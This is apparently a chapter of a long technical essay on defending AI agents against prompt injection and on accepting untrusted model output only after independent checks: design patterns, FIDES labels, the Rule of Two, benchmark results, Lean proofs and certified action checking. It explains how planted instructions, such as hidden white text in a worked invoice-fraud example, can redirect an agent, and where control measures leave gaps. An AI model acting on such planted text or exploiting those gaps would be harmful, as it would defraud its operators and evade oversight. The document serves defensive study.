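These measures rely on equipment and staff instead of on the model. Such tests can find a gap but cannot prove that there are none. Each new connector, shared folder or emergency login may add a route, so the company has to repeat the tests after every such change, including changes unrelated to the assistant.

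## Keeping untrusted data from directing an agent

A permission table limits what the invoice assistant can do, but an outsider may still be able to choose which of the permitted actions it takes through prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that the model reads. The attacker needs no password or access to the company's computers. The instruction can be invisible to people, since white text on a white page, for example, may still reach the model.

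### Why defences inside the model give no guarantee

A model usually receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the documents it is working on as one long sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, compare this with an old weakness in databases. Programs used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. The remedy was to send the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, so that the text could not be run as a command, whereas ordinary agents give the model only one channel.

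Bhattarai and Vu present a theorem about models that receive trusted and untrusted text in one stream, where only the text's content and the model's own computation determine what counts as an instruction. They argue that, for any such model, an attacker could write some text that has a nonzero probability of being treated as a trusted instruction. Their proof is only a sketch, and it does not seem to rule out a model that happens to separate the two kinds of text correctly every time. But nobody knows how to confirm that a particular model does so, and a company would need that confirmation before relying on the model.

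*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks succeeded every time against a combination of two methods for training models to separate instructions from data. Twelve other defences failed about as easily. Newer models resist attacks much better, but Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.7 still show some successes, especially when attackers can adapt. Using a second model to screen incoming mail makes an attack harder, but the same text may deceive both models.

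### Six ways to contain a deceived model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some attacks will deceive the model and considers how to prevent harm when they do. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

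The simplest design is the action-selector. The model sees only the user's request and picks an action from a fixed list. Ordinary software carries out the action and shows the result to the user, never to the model, so text planted in a document has no effect on the model. An attack can still arrive in the request, if the user is malicious or pastes something from a website, but it can only trigger an action on the list. The drawback is that the model cannot read anything for the user, so it could help the clerk call up unpaid invoices but not interpret them.

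In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of steps before it sees any outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar, then email the result to John Doe's address. If someone has sent the user a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, the model will read them while carrying out the plan, but they cannot add a step or change the recipient because the plan has already fixed both. They can still change the message, so John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request to approve something, from an address he trusts.

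This design is weaker if the plan leaves important details open. An assistant committed to a plan of finding and moving files could still follow planted instructions about which files to move, and put confidential ones on a public drive.

The map-reduce design gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and must answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a file that is wrongly included, which they could also have achieved by sending a real invoice, but the file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

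Simon Willison proposed the dual model design in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, for instance, software stores the address in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can tell the software to send a message to that variable, and the software fills in the address. This keeps the privileged model safe from instructions in the email, but the address may still be the attacker's, since nobody has checked it.

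Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program. For the calendar request, the program would read the calendar, ask a model without tools to format the entries, and email the result to John Doe. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more varied work than a list of steps. Planted text can still alter the message, and if the program contains a condition that depends on outside data, an attacker may be able to choose which branch runs, but cannot add a new one.

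Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request before writing the reply, so the model that writes the reply never sees the instruction. Anything the agent keeps can still carry an attack. If a medical chatbot replaces the patient's words with a summary, for example, the summary might repeat a planted instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest restricting the summary to a form with no free-text fields.

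The paper recommends combining these designs, since none of them suits every use. Most still let an attacker influence the content of some output, and whether that matters depends on where the output goes next. Software can track this influence if it records where each piece of data came from.

### Labels for origin and secrecy

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

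Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The secrecy label is the set of people who may read it. When software or a model produces something new from data x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

- integrity: trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers: readers(x) ∩ readers(y), the people who may read both

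For example, suppose the clerk and the finance director may read the company's list of suppliers, and the clerk, the director and a paper merchant may read an email from that merchant. A summary that draws on both documents is untrusted, and only the clerk and the director may read it. The same rule applies to everything a language model writes. Nobody can tell which parts of its input affected its output, so the software assumes all of them did.

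Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a rule for that tool, so the check doesn't depend on recognising suspicious text. FIDES uses two main rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A message may go out only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. A designer can require either rule or both, and can let some arguments be untrusted, such as the body of a message whose recipient must be trusted.

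With these rules alone, an agent could do very little after opening its first email, because the email would make the model's whole context untrusted and the code would block every later action with consequences. FIDES therefore adopts the dual model design. It puts untrusted data into variables, so the planning model's context stays trusted. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a variable, or it can read the variable itself, which makes its own context untrusted.

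As a compromise, the software can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a short list, and record this restriction in the label. A company may then let such an answer affect a consequential action, because one yes or no gives an attacker only one bit of influence, whereas a free-text answer could contain new instructions.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES controls direct flows, in which an output contains secret data or something computed from it. But an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If the agent wrote to a supplier only when the company was short of cash, the supplier could infer the shortage from receiving a letter, even if the letter contained nothing about it. Blocking these leaks would mean forbidding almost every outward action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

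They also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. In the formal safety claim, the labels support one statement about every policy in Π: whatever rule the planning model follows, text that never reaches it cannot affect its decisions. But a planning model with a hidden goal could request a harmful transfer after reading only trusted data, and the request would pass the label check. The company therefore still needs its list of approved accounts.

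### One malicious invoice

Suppose an email arrives under the paper merchant's name with an invoice for order 2291, which is a real order. The email also contains text in white type saying that the merchant's bank details have changed and telling the assistant to pay the new account today, then email the full list of suppliers to the sender.

If a single model read the mail and called the tools, it might do all of this, except where the payment system or a missing permission stopped it. Suppose instead that the company uses labels and the narrow version of the payment tool. With this version, the assistant selects an open order, and the payment system takes the account and amount from that order.

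1. Software fetches the email, labels it untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planning model learns only that a new message exists.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model which order the message refers to. The software accepts only one of the 400 open order numbers or "none". The quarantined model reads the white text and may well believe it, but it has no tools, and a bank account is not a permitted answer.
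3. The answer is 2291. The software labels it untrusted and notes that it came from a fixed list.
4. The planning model requests payment of that order. The strict rule would refuse, because an untrusted value determines what the assistant pays. The company has written an exception for order numbers from the list, so the request goes through.
5. The payment system pays the account on the order, which belongs to the real merchant. No component has used the attacker's account number.
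6. The planning model sends an acknowledgement. If its text drew on the list of suppliers, the software would block it, because the sender is not a permitted reader of that list.

The attacker gains little here, but the merchant has received payment early, perhaps for paper that never arrived. With 401 possible answers, each email gives its writer less than nine bits of influence, but there is no limit on the number of emails. An attacker who knew or guessed many order numbers could cause many early payments, so the company still needs its cap of ten transfers a day. The payment system should also refuse to pay for the same order twice.

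The assistant cannot work alone without the exception in step 4. Every invoice comes from outside, so under the strict rule a person would have to approve every payment. The design can only make the exception narrow. If the company had allowed any untrusted account number, the labels would not have protected against this email.

The labels must also be correct. The company can treat orders as trusted because only the finance director creates them. If it later lets suppliers update their own contact and bank details in the order database, the software will still label those records as trusted, and an outsider will be able to choose where the money goes.

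Agents with memory can also lose track of which data is untrusted. Suppose the assistant saves a note about the merchant's "new bank details" on Monday and reads it on Friday. If the software has not kept the label marking the note as untrusted, the attacker's text now looks like the company's own data. *SPA* (2026) addresses such delayed attacks by keeping labels on stored data from one request to the next. The planning model must write a complete program before any tool runs, and it can use the stored data later without reading it.

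### The Rule of Two and restricted defaults

Labelling every field in a company's systems is a lot of work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser test that a developer can apply in a few minutes. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
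- it can change things or communicate with the outside

A serious attack on an agent needs a way in, something worth reaching, and a way to cause an effect. Removing any one of these prevents the attack. An email assistant, for example, could read only mail from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. An agent that has to read untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect others needs supervision, such as a person's approval.

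The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads mail from strangers, has access to the company's orders, and can request payments. If the company splits it into two models, the quarantined model handles untrusted input without any tools, and the planning model uses the tools but reads only trusted data. The narrow exception for order numbers still connects the two models, so the company has to examine that connection separately.

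The third option for the email assistant offers less protection than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against treating email to colleagues as safe, because planted text could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore an alert, and a colleague who complied would complete the attack. Meta says the rule targets the most severe consequences of prompt injection and does not replace least privilege or other defences.

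Some products already apply fixed rules by default. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot Chat in the editor Visual Studio Code, can use read-only tools by itself but needs the user's approval for the rest. This rule is easy to enforce because it depends only on the tool, but for the same reason it requires approval for many harmless actions and may miss some harmful ones. For example, a request for a web page only reads data, but an agent can put a secret in the address it requests. In an example of a travel assistant, Meta prevents this by allowing only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones the agent has composed. OpenAI advises companies that access controls must remain effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, which rules out any control that relies on the agent's cooperation.

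### Measured security and lost usefulness

Most tests of these systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It plants attacks in the data that agents read, then checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the benchmark's 97 tasks. An ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks, while FIDES with its label checks on carried out none. With the checks off, FIDES carried out 21, about as many as the best defence without guarantees. These attacks succeeded because the planning model sometimes read a variable and followed the instructions in it.

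That zero partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could come from a field they had labelled trusted. They labelled the amounts of past transactions trusted, for example, although an outsider can choose how much to send. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers reclassified these after reading them. For every agent they tested, they excluded cases in which an attack only altered some text or used an action that the rules allowed. The result is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but little evidence that a company will label its own data correctly.

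Without any attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks across the four environments, while FIDES completed 50 per cent. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES did 8 per cent better than a basic agent, but that agent was subject to the same checks and could not hide data. In banking, the ordinary agent completed 98.8 per cent of tasks and FIDES completed 52.5 per cent. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says, which the rules forbid.

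Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, object to this kind of comparison. The ordinary agent's score assumes that it may take any action, while companies often make such agents ask for approval first. FIDES's score assumes that nobody is available to approve anything. They therefore count the approvals each agent needs. They also built a new agent, Prudentia, which adds two things to FIDES. It tells the planning model what the rules are, so the model can plan around them, and it lets the model ask the user to declare a piece of data trusted. Their results on AgentDojo include:

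| Model and agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5, ordinary agent | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

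With GPT-4o, the labels still hurt performance considerably. With GPT-5, Prudentia working alone completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with a person approving every consequential action. GPT-5 was much better at working with data it could not see. This is encouraging because it suggests that separating data hurts performance less as models improve, while the check itself stays the same.

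The ordinary agent's 52 approvals also assume that the reviewer rejects every action an attacker has caused, but tired reviewers will miss some. Kolluri and colleagues tested actual attacks on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites. Between 14.6 and 61.1 per cent of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site, and none diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed more of the users' tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, apparently because the planted text no longer interfered. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never needed to read the hidden text.

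The extra models and planning steps cost money. In AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o, a simple agent with labels cost about 0.4 US cents per task and Prudentia about 3.9 cents, by the researchers' rough estimates. If processing an invoice cost the same as one of those tasks, 50,000 invoices a year would cost about $1,900 with Prudentia instead of $190, which is still less than one fraudulent payment at the company's £2,000 limit.

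These completion rates may overstate how useful the restricted agents are. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. On the rest, a defence can look secure and useful just by making the agent follow its first plan. Costa and colleagues use a broader test: whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. By that test, 44 per cent of the banking tasks are hard for a fixed plan. Either way, restrictions would probably lower completion rates more on work with many surprises than they do on the benchmark.

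### Whether general-purpose agents can accept fixed boundaries

Bhattarai and Vu claim that fixed boundaries outside the model are necessary for any agent that must never take a forbidden action. They argue that better training does not help, because even a perfectly well-meaning model cannot determine who wrote a sentence if its input does not contain that information. They limit the claim to preventing actions and data flows that the rules forbid, which they call authorization security. Such boundaries would not stop an agent with permission to send email from sending a harmful message.

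Their proposed design assumes less than FIDES. The model that plans also reads the untrusted documents, and they accept that an attacker may control it completely. It can only propose actions from a fixed vocabulary, which a separate program accepts or rejects. Security then depends on that program's rules, which are easy to get wrong. One of their example rules denies access to confidential data when the most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms. Planted text could tell the model to wait until a trusted message arrives and then act. The combining rule in FIDES prevents this, because a context that has contained untrusted data stays untrusted.

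Bhattarai and Vu argue that such systems need not be too restrictive, because whoever deploys the agent chooses the vocabulary and can extend it to any legitimate use. They say the boundaries should block fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10 per cent, but they report no measurements. On AgentDojo, FIDES with GPT-4o misses the task-success target by a wide margin, while Prudentia with GPT-5 meets it.

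*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) also favours defences outside the model, but it argues that general-purpose agents need more freedom to revise their plans, and sometimes their security rules, while they work. Suppose a supplier writes that an item is out of stock and offers a substitute at a different price. A person would read the offer and decide what to do, but an agent with a fixed plan can do so only if somebody foresaw the situation.

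The reason for the new plan is in the supplier's email. If the planning model reads the email, the new plan is no longer independent of untrusted text, so another model or a person has to approve it. If a model approves it, safety again depends on an assumption about how a model behaves. If a person does, the agent is less autonomous, though Prudentia shows how to reduce the number of interruptions. When an email lists ten tasks, the user can declare the email trusted once instead of approving ten actions. But she then also approves any text hidden in white that she has not seen. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safer approval screen to future work.

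Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the trade-off. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular applications instead. The necessity claim is convincing for those who need a guarantee, but not everyone does. Someone planning a holiday may reasonably prefer a flexible agent that an attacker occasionally deceives, provided it cannot spend much money. The company can use both kinds. An agent that revises its plans freely can read the supplier's offer and draft a reply for the clerk, as long as it has no access to the payment system, while the restricted assistant keeps paying invoices that match an order.

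## Accepting a model's work only after an independent check

Keeping the drafting agent away from the payment system protects the company's money, but the clerk still has to decide whether to use what the agent writes. For some work, she can decide without any opinion about the model, because the answer is easy to check even though it is hard to find.

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding the smaller one, 1,009, by trying the primes in order takes 169 attempts, while confirming the answer 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the 600-digit numbers that protect encrypted connections, but a laptop can multiply two proposed factors almost instantly. The multiplication gives the same result whether the factors came from an honest mathematician, a hostile model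 or a guess.

The invoice assistant could face a similar problem. Suppose the company must pay six invoices by Wednesday, for £1,900, £1,600, £1,500, £1,500, £1,400 and £1,100, and its bank lets it send at most £3,000 a day. The assistant proposes:

- Monday: £1,900 and £1,100
- Tuesday: £1,600 and £1,400
- Wednesday: £1,500 and £1,500

A short program can confirm that each invoice appears exactly once and that no day's total exceeds £3,000. If the assistant swapped the £1,100 and £1,400 payments, Monday's total would be £3,300 and the program would reject the schedule. There are only 729 ways to assign six invoices to three days, so the program could also try them all. With 40 invoices and 20 days there are about 10^52 possible assignments, and no known method finds a valid schedule quickly in every case, but the check only has to add up 40 amounts.

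A model is given a problem x and returns an answer y. A checker is sound if it accepts y only when y is a correct answer to x. With a sound checker, no policy in Π can get a wrong answer accepted, so the probability of acting on a wrong answer is at most the probability that the checker is unsound. A sound checker that rejects some correct answers wastes work but is still safe.

The guarantee covers only the properties that the checker tests. When several schedules are valid, the assistant can choose among them by criteria the checker doesn't test, for example by always paying one supplier last. If the assistant replies that no valid schedule exists, the program has no schedule to check. The multiplication check must also require both factors to be greater than 1, because 1 × 1,022,117 gives the right product too.

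### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are also often easier to check than to find, but an expert may need months to check a long one. A proof assistant lets a computer do the checking. In Lean, currently the best-known proof assistant, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The software breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents this kind of checking as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. As with Dafny, a model can safely write the whole proof.

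The trusted base then consists of the kernel, the axioms, the computer and the formal statement of the theorem. Lean lets users add axioms and leave gaps in a proof with the keyword "sorry". Anyone who accepts proofs from a model has to forbid both, because otherwise the model could assume the theorem instead of proving it.

Like Anderson's reference monitor, the kernel should be small enough for people to examine completely. This matters more when a model writes the proofs, because a model that submits millions of attempts and keeps whichever one passes is in effect also searching for mistakes in the kernel. Running each accepted proof through a second kernel, written by different people, reduces the risk that such a mistake lets an invalid proof pass.

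### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that 42 per cent of the released results came with a complete Lean proof.

People had to check the rest, and some soon turned out to be wrong. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI withdrew all three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, as Infobae's *Un error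 obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

Errors in a few of 722 manuscripts are not alarming, and human mathematicians also publish proofs that need repair. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, which OpenAI itself warned might contain errors. Readers have little way to tell which of these unformalised proofs are wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof.

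If someone picks the best-looking proofs from thousands of attempts, the selection will favour errors that are hard to spot. But if a kernel is sound, its result for one proof does not depend on how many others failed.

OpenAI had avoided this problem in August, when it released ten results with a Lean proof of each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that the accompanying document ran to 249 pages. A reader who wants to know only whether the theorems are true can skip most of those pages and study the formal statements. Checking the statements still takes an expert, because one can differ from the original problem in some small condition. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

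A check of this kind also requires access to the proof. Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. Until the committee releases the proof, outside mathematicians cannot check the result themselves.

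### Correct theorem, different argument

Even a correct formal statement may leave the written paper unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra this theorem:

if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

They also supplied a faulty proof, which factored p as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression equals −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, but this did not show that the original argument was correct.

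Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's September announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had published both to show that solutions can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function's transform, using up to four further derivatives of the function itself. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also uses a different inequality, with a different argument, to bound a term involving pressure.

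These mismatches arise because the model revises a formal proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't check the proof against the written paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to get the proof accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is harmless for someone who needs only the theorem, but it matters to someone who wants to use a lemma from the paper, because no machine has checked that lemma as written.

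They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text into a formal language without changing its meaning, since resolving an ambiguity can be harder than the halting problem. An expert can still check a particular translation carefully, and someone has to, because no general-purpose program can always get it right.

### Verified software

Machine-checked proofs can also show that a program's output meets a specification for every possible input. A company could accept such a program from a model it did not trust, as long as the proof passed the check and the specification was right.

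Specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose the company asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from the list of invoices to pay. If the specification requires only that no invoice appear twice in the output, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The company can add that every invoice in the input must appear in the output, but then the program may also output invoices that were never in the input, so the specification needs a third clause to forbid that. Someone also has to define "the same invoice". If the specification compares only invoice numbers, the program will treat bills from two suppliers as duplicates whenever they share a number, even though it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

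Verification has a good record on the parts of a program it covers. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported using randomly generated programs to test compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Every conventional compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without warning. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts the proof did not cover.

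The main obstacle to verifying software has been the labour involved. The proof for the seL4 kernel, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, models began to do much of this work. Claude models, for example, wrote the proofs for Moon and Varshney's agent framework. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the August model formalising its own arguments. Proving theorems is not the same as verifying large programs, but both require a long and tedious argument that a proof checker accepts, so verified software will probably take less human labour to produce.

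Writing the specification will then be a larger share of the work. As Moon and Varshney found, a proof checker can accept a rule that forbids nothing. If a model supplies a program, its specification and a plain-English explanation, the proof checker compares only the program and the specification. A person has to check that the specification matches the explanation, and that both match what the company wanted.

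### Checking a sequence of actions

A proof about a program can take days to prepare, but an agent's next few actions may need checking within seconds. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study problems that already have a trusted solver, a conventional program that finds safe, low-cost actions but is slow. A model can draft several actions quickly. Their method uses as much of each draft as it can verify and calls the solver only when it has to.

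Suppose the system controls a household battery, and decides every hour how much to charge or discharge it. There are limits on the battery and the grid connection that it must never exceed. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model drafts a sequence of actions, for example for the next four hours.
2. A verifier simulates them in order. At the first action that would break a limit, it discards that action and everything after it.
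3. A second check looks at cost. It finds the longest remaining prefix (an opening part of the sequence) that is not too expensive.
4. The system carries out that prefix, and the model drafts again. If no prefix qualifies, the solver supplies one action, which the verifier also checks before the system carries it out.

For the cost check, let V(s) be an estimate of what it would cost to finish the day from state s if the solver made every decision. A prefix that costs g and leads from s to s′ is acceptable if:

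g + V(s′) ≤ V(s) + τV(s)

Here τ is a tolerance, such as 4 per cent. If V(s) is £10.00, the total on the left may be at most £10.40. A draft of four safe actions might give these figures:

| Length of prefix | Cost so far | Estimated cost of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.60 | £9.45 | £10.05 |
| 2 | £1.10 | £9.10 | £10.20 |
| 3 | £1.70 | £8.65 | £10.35 |
| 4 | £2.40 | £8.30 | £10.70 |

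The system would carry out the first three actions and discard the fourth.

Whichever policy in Π produces the drafts, the system is safe because it carries out only actions that the verifier has accepted. But the solver must have a safe action available in every state the system can reach, so the verifier has to keep the system within a recoverable set, as a guard does. In a power network, for example, the verifier would have to stop a model from switching off a generator just before demand rises if the generator must then stay off for hours. Zhou and colleagues assume that the system never reaches a state without a safe action.

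The cost guarantee comes from summing the inequalities over the day. If V is exact, each accepted prefix costs at most V(s) − V(s′) + τV(s). Each prefix starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values of V cancel. The total is at most the cost of using the solver throughout, plus τV(s) for each accepted prefix. A tolerance of 4 per cent therefore does not limit the whole day's excess to 4 per cent. If V may be wrong by up to ε, each accepted prefix can add a further (2 + τ)ε, because the inequality includes the estimate at the end of the prefix and 1 + τ times the estimate at the start.

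Zhou and colleagues use a neural network to estimate V but require an exact safety check. A learned check with a small error could approve an unsafe action just over the limit, whereas an error in V can only waste money.

### What the experiments measured

Six language models drafted actions for the battery on 50 simulated days each. "Unguarded" in this table means that the system carried out the drafts without checks, and the extra costs are relative to using the solver for every decision:

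| Model | Days with a broken limit, unguarded | Extra cost, unguarded | Extra cost with checks | Solver calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42.1% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35.3% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36.2% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | not comparable | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | not comparable | 3.2% | 66.7% |

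With the checks, no model broke a limit on any day. Without them, the model with 12 billion parameters, the only one mentioned in the paper's abstract, broke a limit on 98 per cent of days. Four of the six models never broke one even without checks, so the result does not show that language models generally ignore such limits. The differences between the models also show that one model's record reveals little about another's, even within the same family.

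The proof already comes close to guaranteeing the zero violations seen with checks, because the verifier predicted the battery's state exactly. A real battery would be less predictable. In a separate test, the researchers added errors of up to 20 per cent of the full range to the verifier's predictions. The system still broke no limits, although it avoided only 44.5 per cent of solver calls, down from 63.5 per cent. However, no proof covers the noisy case, and a draft designed to exploit the errors might cause violations.

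Zhou and colleagues also built attackers that knew everything about the checks and designed each draft to break a limit. Without the checks, these attackers succeeded in every run. With the checks, they never succeeded, and the solver ended up making every decision, so the attack only caused delay. Another attacker kept within the limits and tried to run up costs. In a power-station problem, it pushed every accepted prefix beyond its nominal cost allowance. The cost guarantee depends on V being accurate in the states the system visits, and an attacker who helps to choose those states can steer the system to ones where V is inaccurate.

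The method saves the most time when the solver is slow. In the power-station problem, the system had to decide which generators to run over 48 periods. With drafts from Qwen3-8B, it was 2.96 times as fast as the solver alone on average, or 2.02 times as fast in total time, at 2.1 per cent extra cost. With drafts from a simple rule that proposed leaving the generators as they were, it was 1.79 times as fast in total time. That comparison favours the language model, because it had a tolerance of 15 per cent and the simple rule had 4 per cent. When both had 4 per cent, the speed-ups in total time were 1.85 and 1.79. For this problem, most of the benefit came from the checking method, and the simple rule's drafts were nearly as good as the language model's.

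### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

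In the formal safety claim, P(harm | π, A, E) ≤ ε, the specification defines harm, the world model describes the environment E, and the verifier proves the inequality. In the battery experiment, the world model was the battery's equations, the specification was the list of limits, and the verifier was a short simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for much harder problems.

Dalrymple was then a programme director at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. ARIA committed £59 million to a similar programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA planned to use advanced AI to help build world models and proofs, and to have a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within the resulting guarantees. The intended applications included electricity networks.

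Critics object that nobody has an adequate formal model of most things that matter to safety. Engineers have good equations for batteries, but not for how a new molecule will affect a human body, how a reader will respond to an argument, or how a society will adapt to a new technology. A specification such as "do not harm anyone" involves the last three. If the world model leaves out how the harm occurs, the verifier can issue a valid certificate for a dangerous action.

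Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs to cover only what is relevant to the task and the specification. Where scientists are unsure, the model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting one. AI systems could also help scientists write more detailed models than they could produce alone.

Allowing for a range of outcomes works well when the range is narrow. If a battery's capacity is uncertain by 5 per cent, the verifier can assume the lowest value and the battery will still be useful. People's reactions are harder to bound. Suppose the company wants a certificate that an email to the paper merchant will not cause him to stop deliveries. A model that allowed for the full range of outcomes would have to include almost any reaction, including offence at a polite message. The verifier could not certify any email, or even a decision not to send one, because he might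 take offence at that too.

Better world models would narrow some of these ranges, and AI may well help to produce them. But a kernel can't verify a world model as it can a proof. Scientists have to test the model's predictions against the world, and the tests cover only the situations they try. A world model written by an untrusted AI might be accurate in all of those situations and wrong in one that mattered. People would have to understand it well enough to notice the error, which becomes harder as the world model gets more detailed.

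In the near future, the approach therefore seems most useful where the specification concerns quantities that engineers can already model. The company could obtain a certificate that a payment schedule will not overdraw its account, provided that its customers pay at least a stated amount by certain dates. The proof could cover every combination of payments that meets this minimum, but the company would still have to judge whether the customers will pay.

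## Oracles, boxed episodes and predictors without goals

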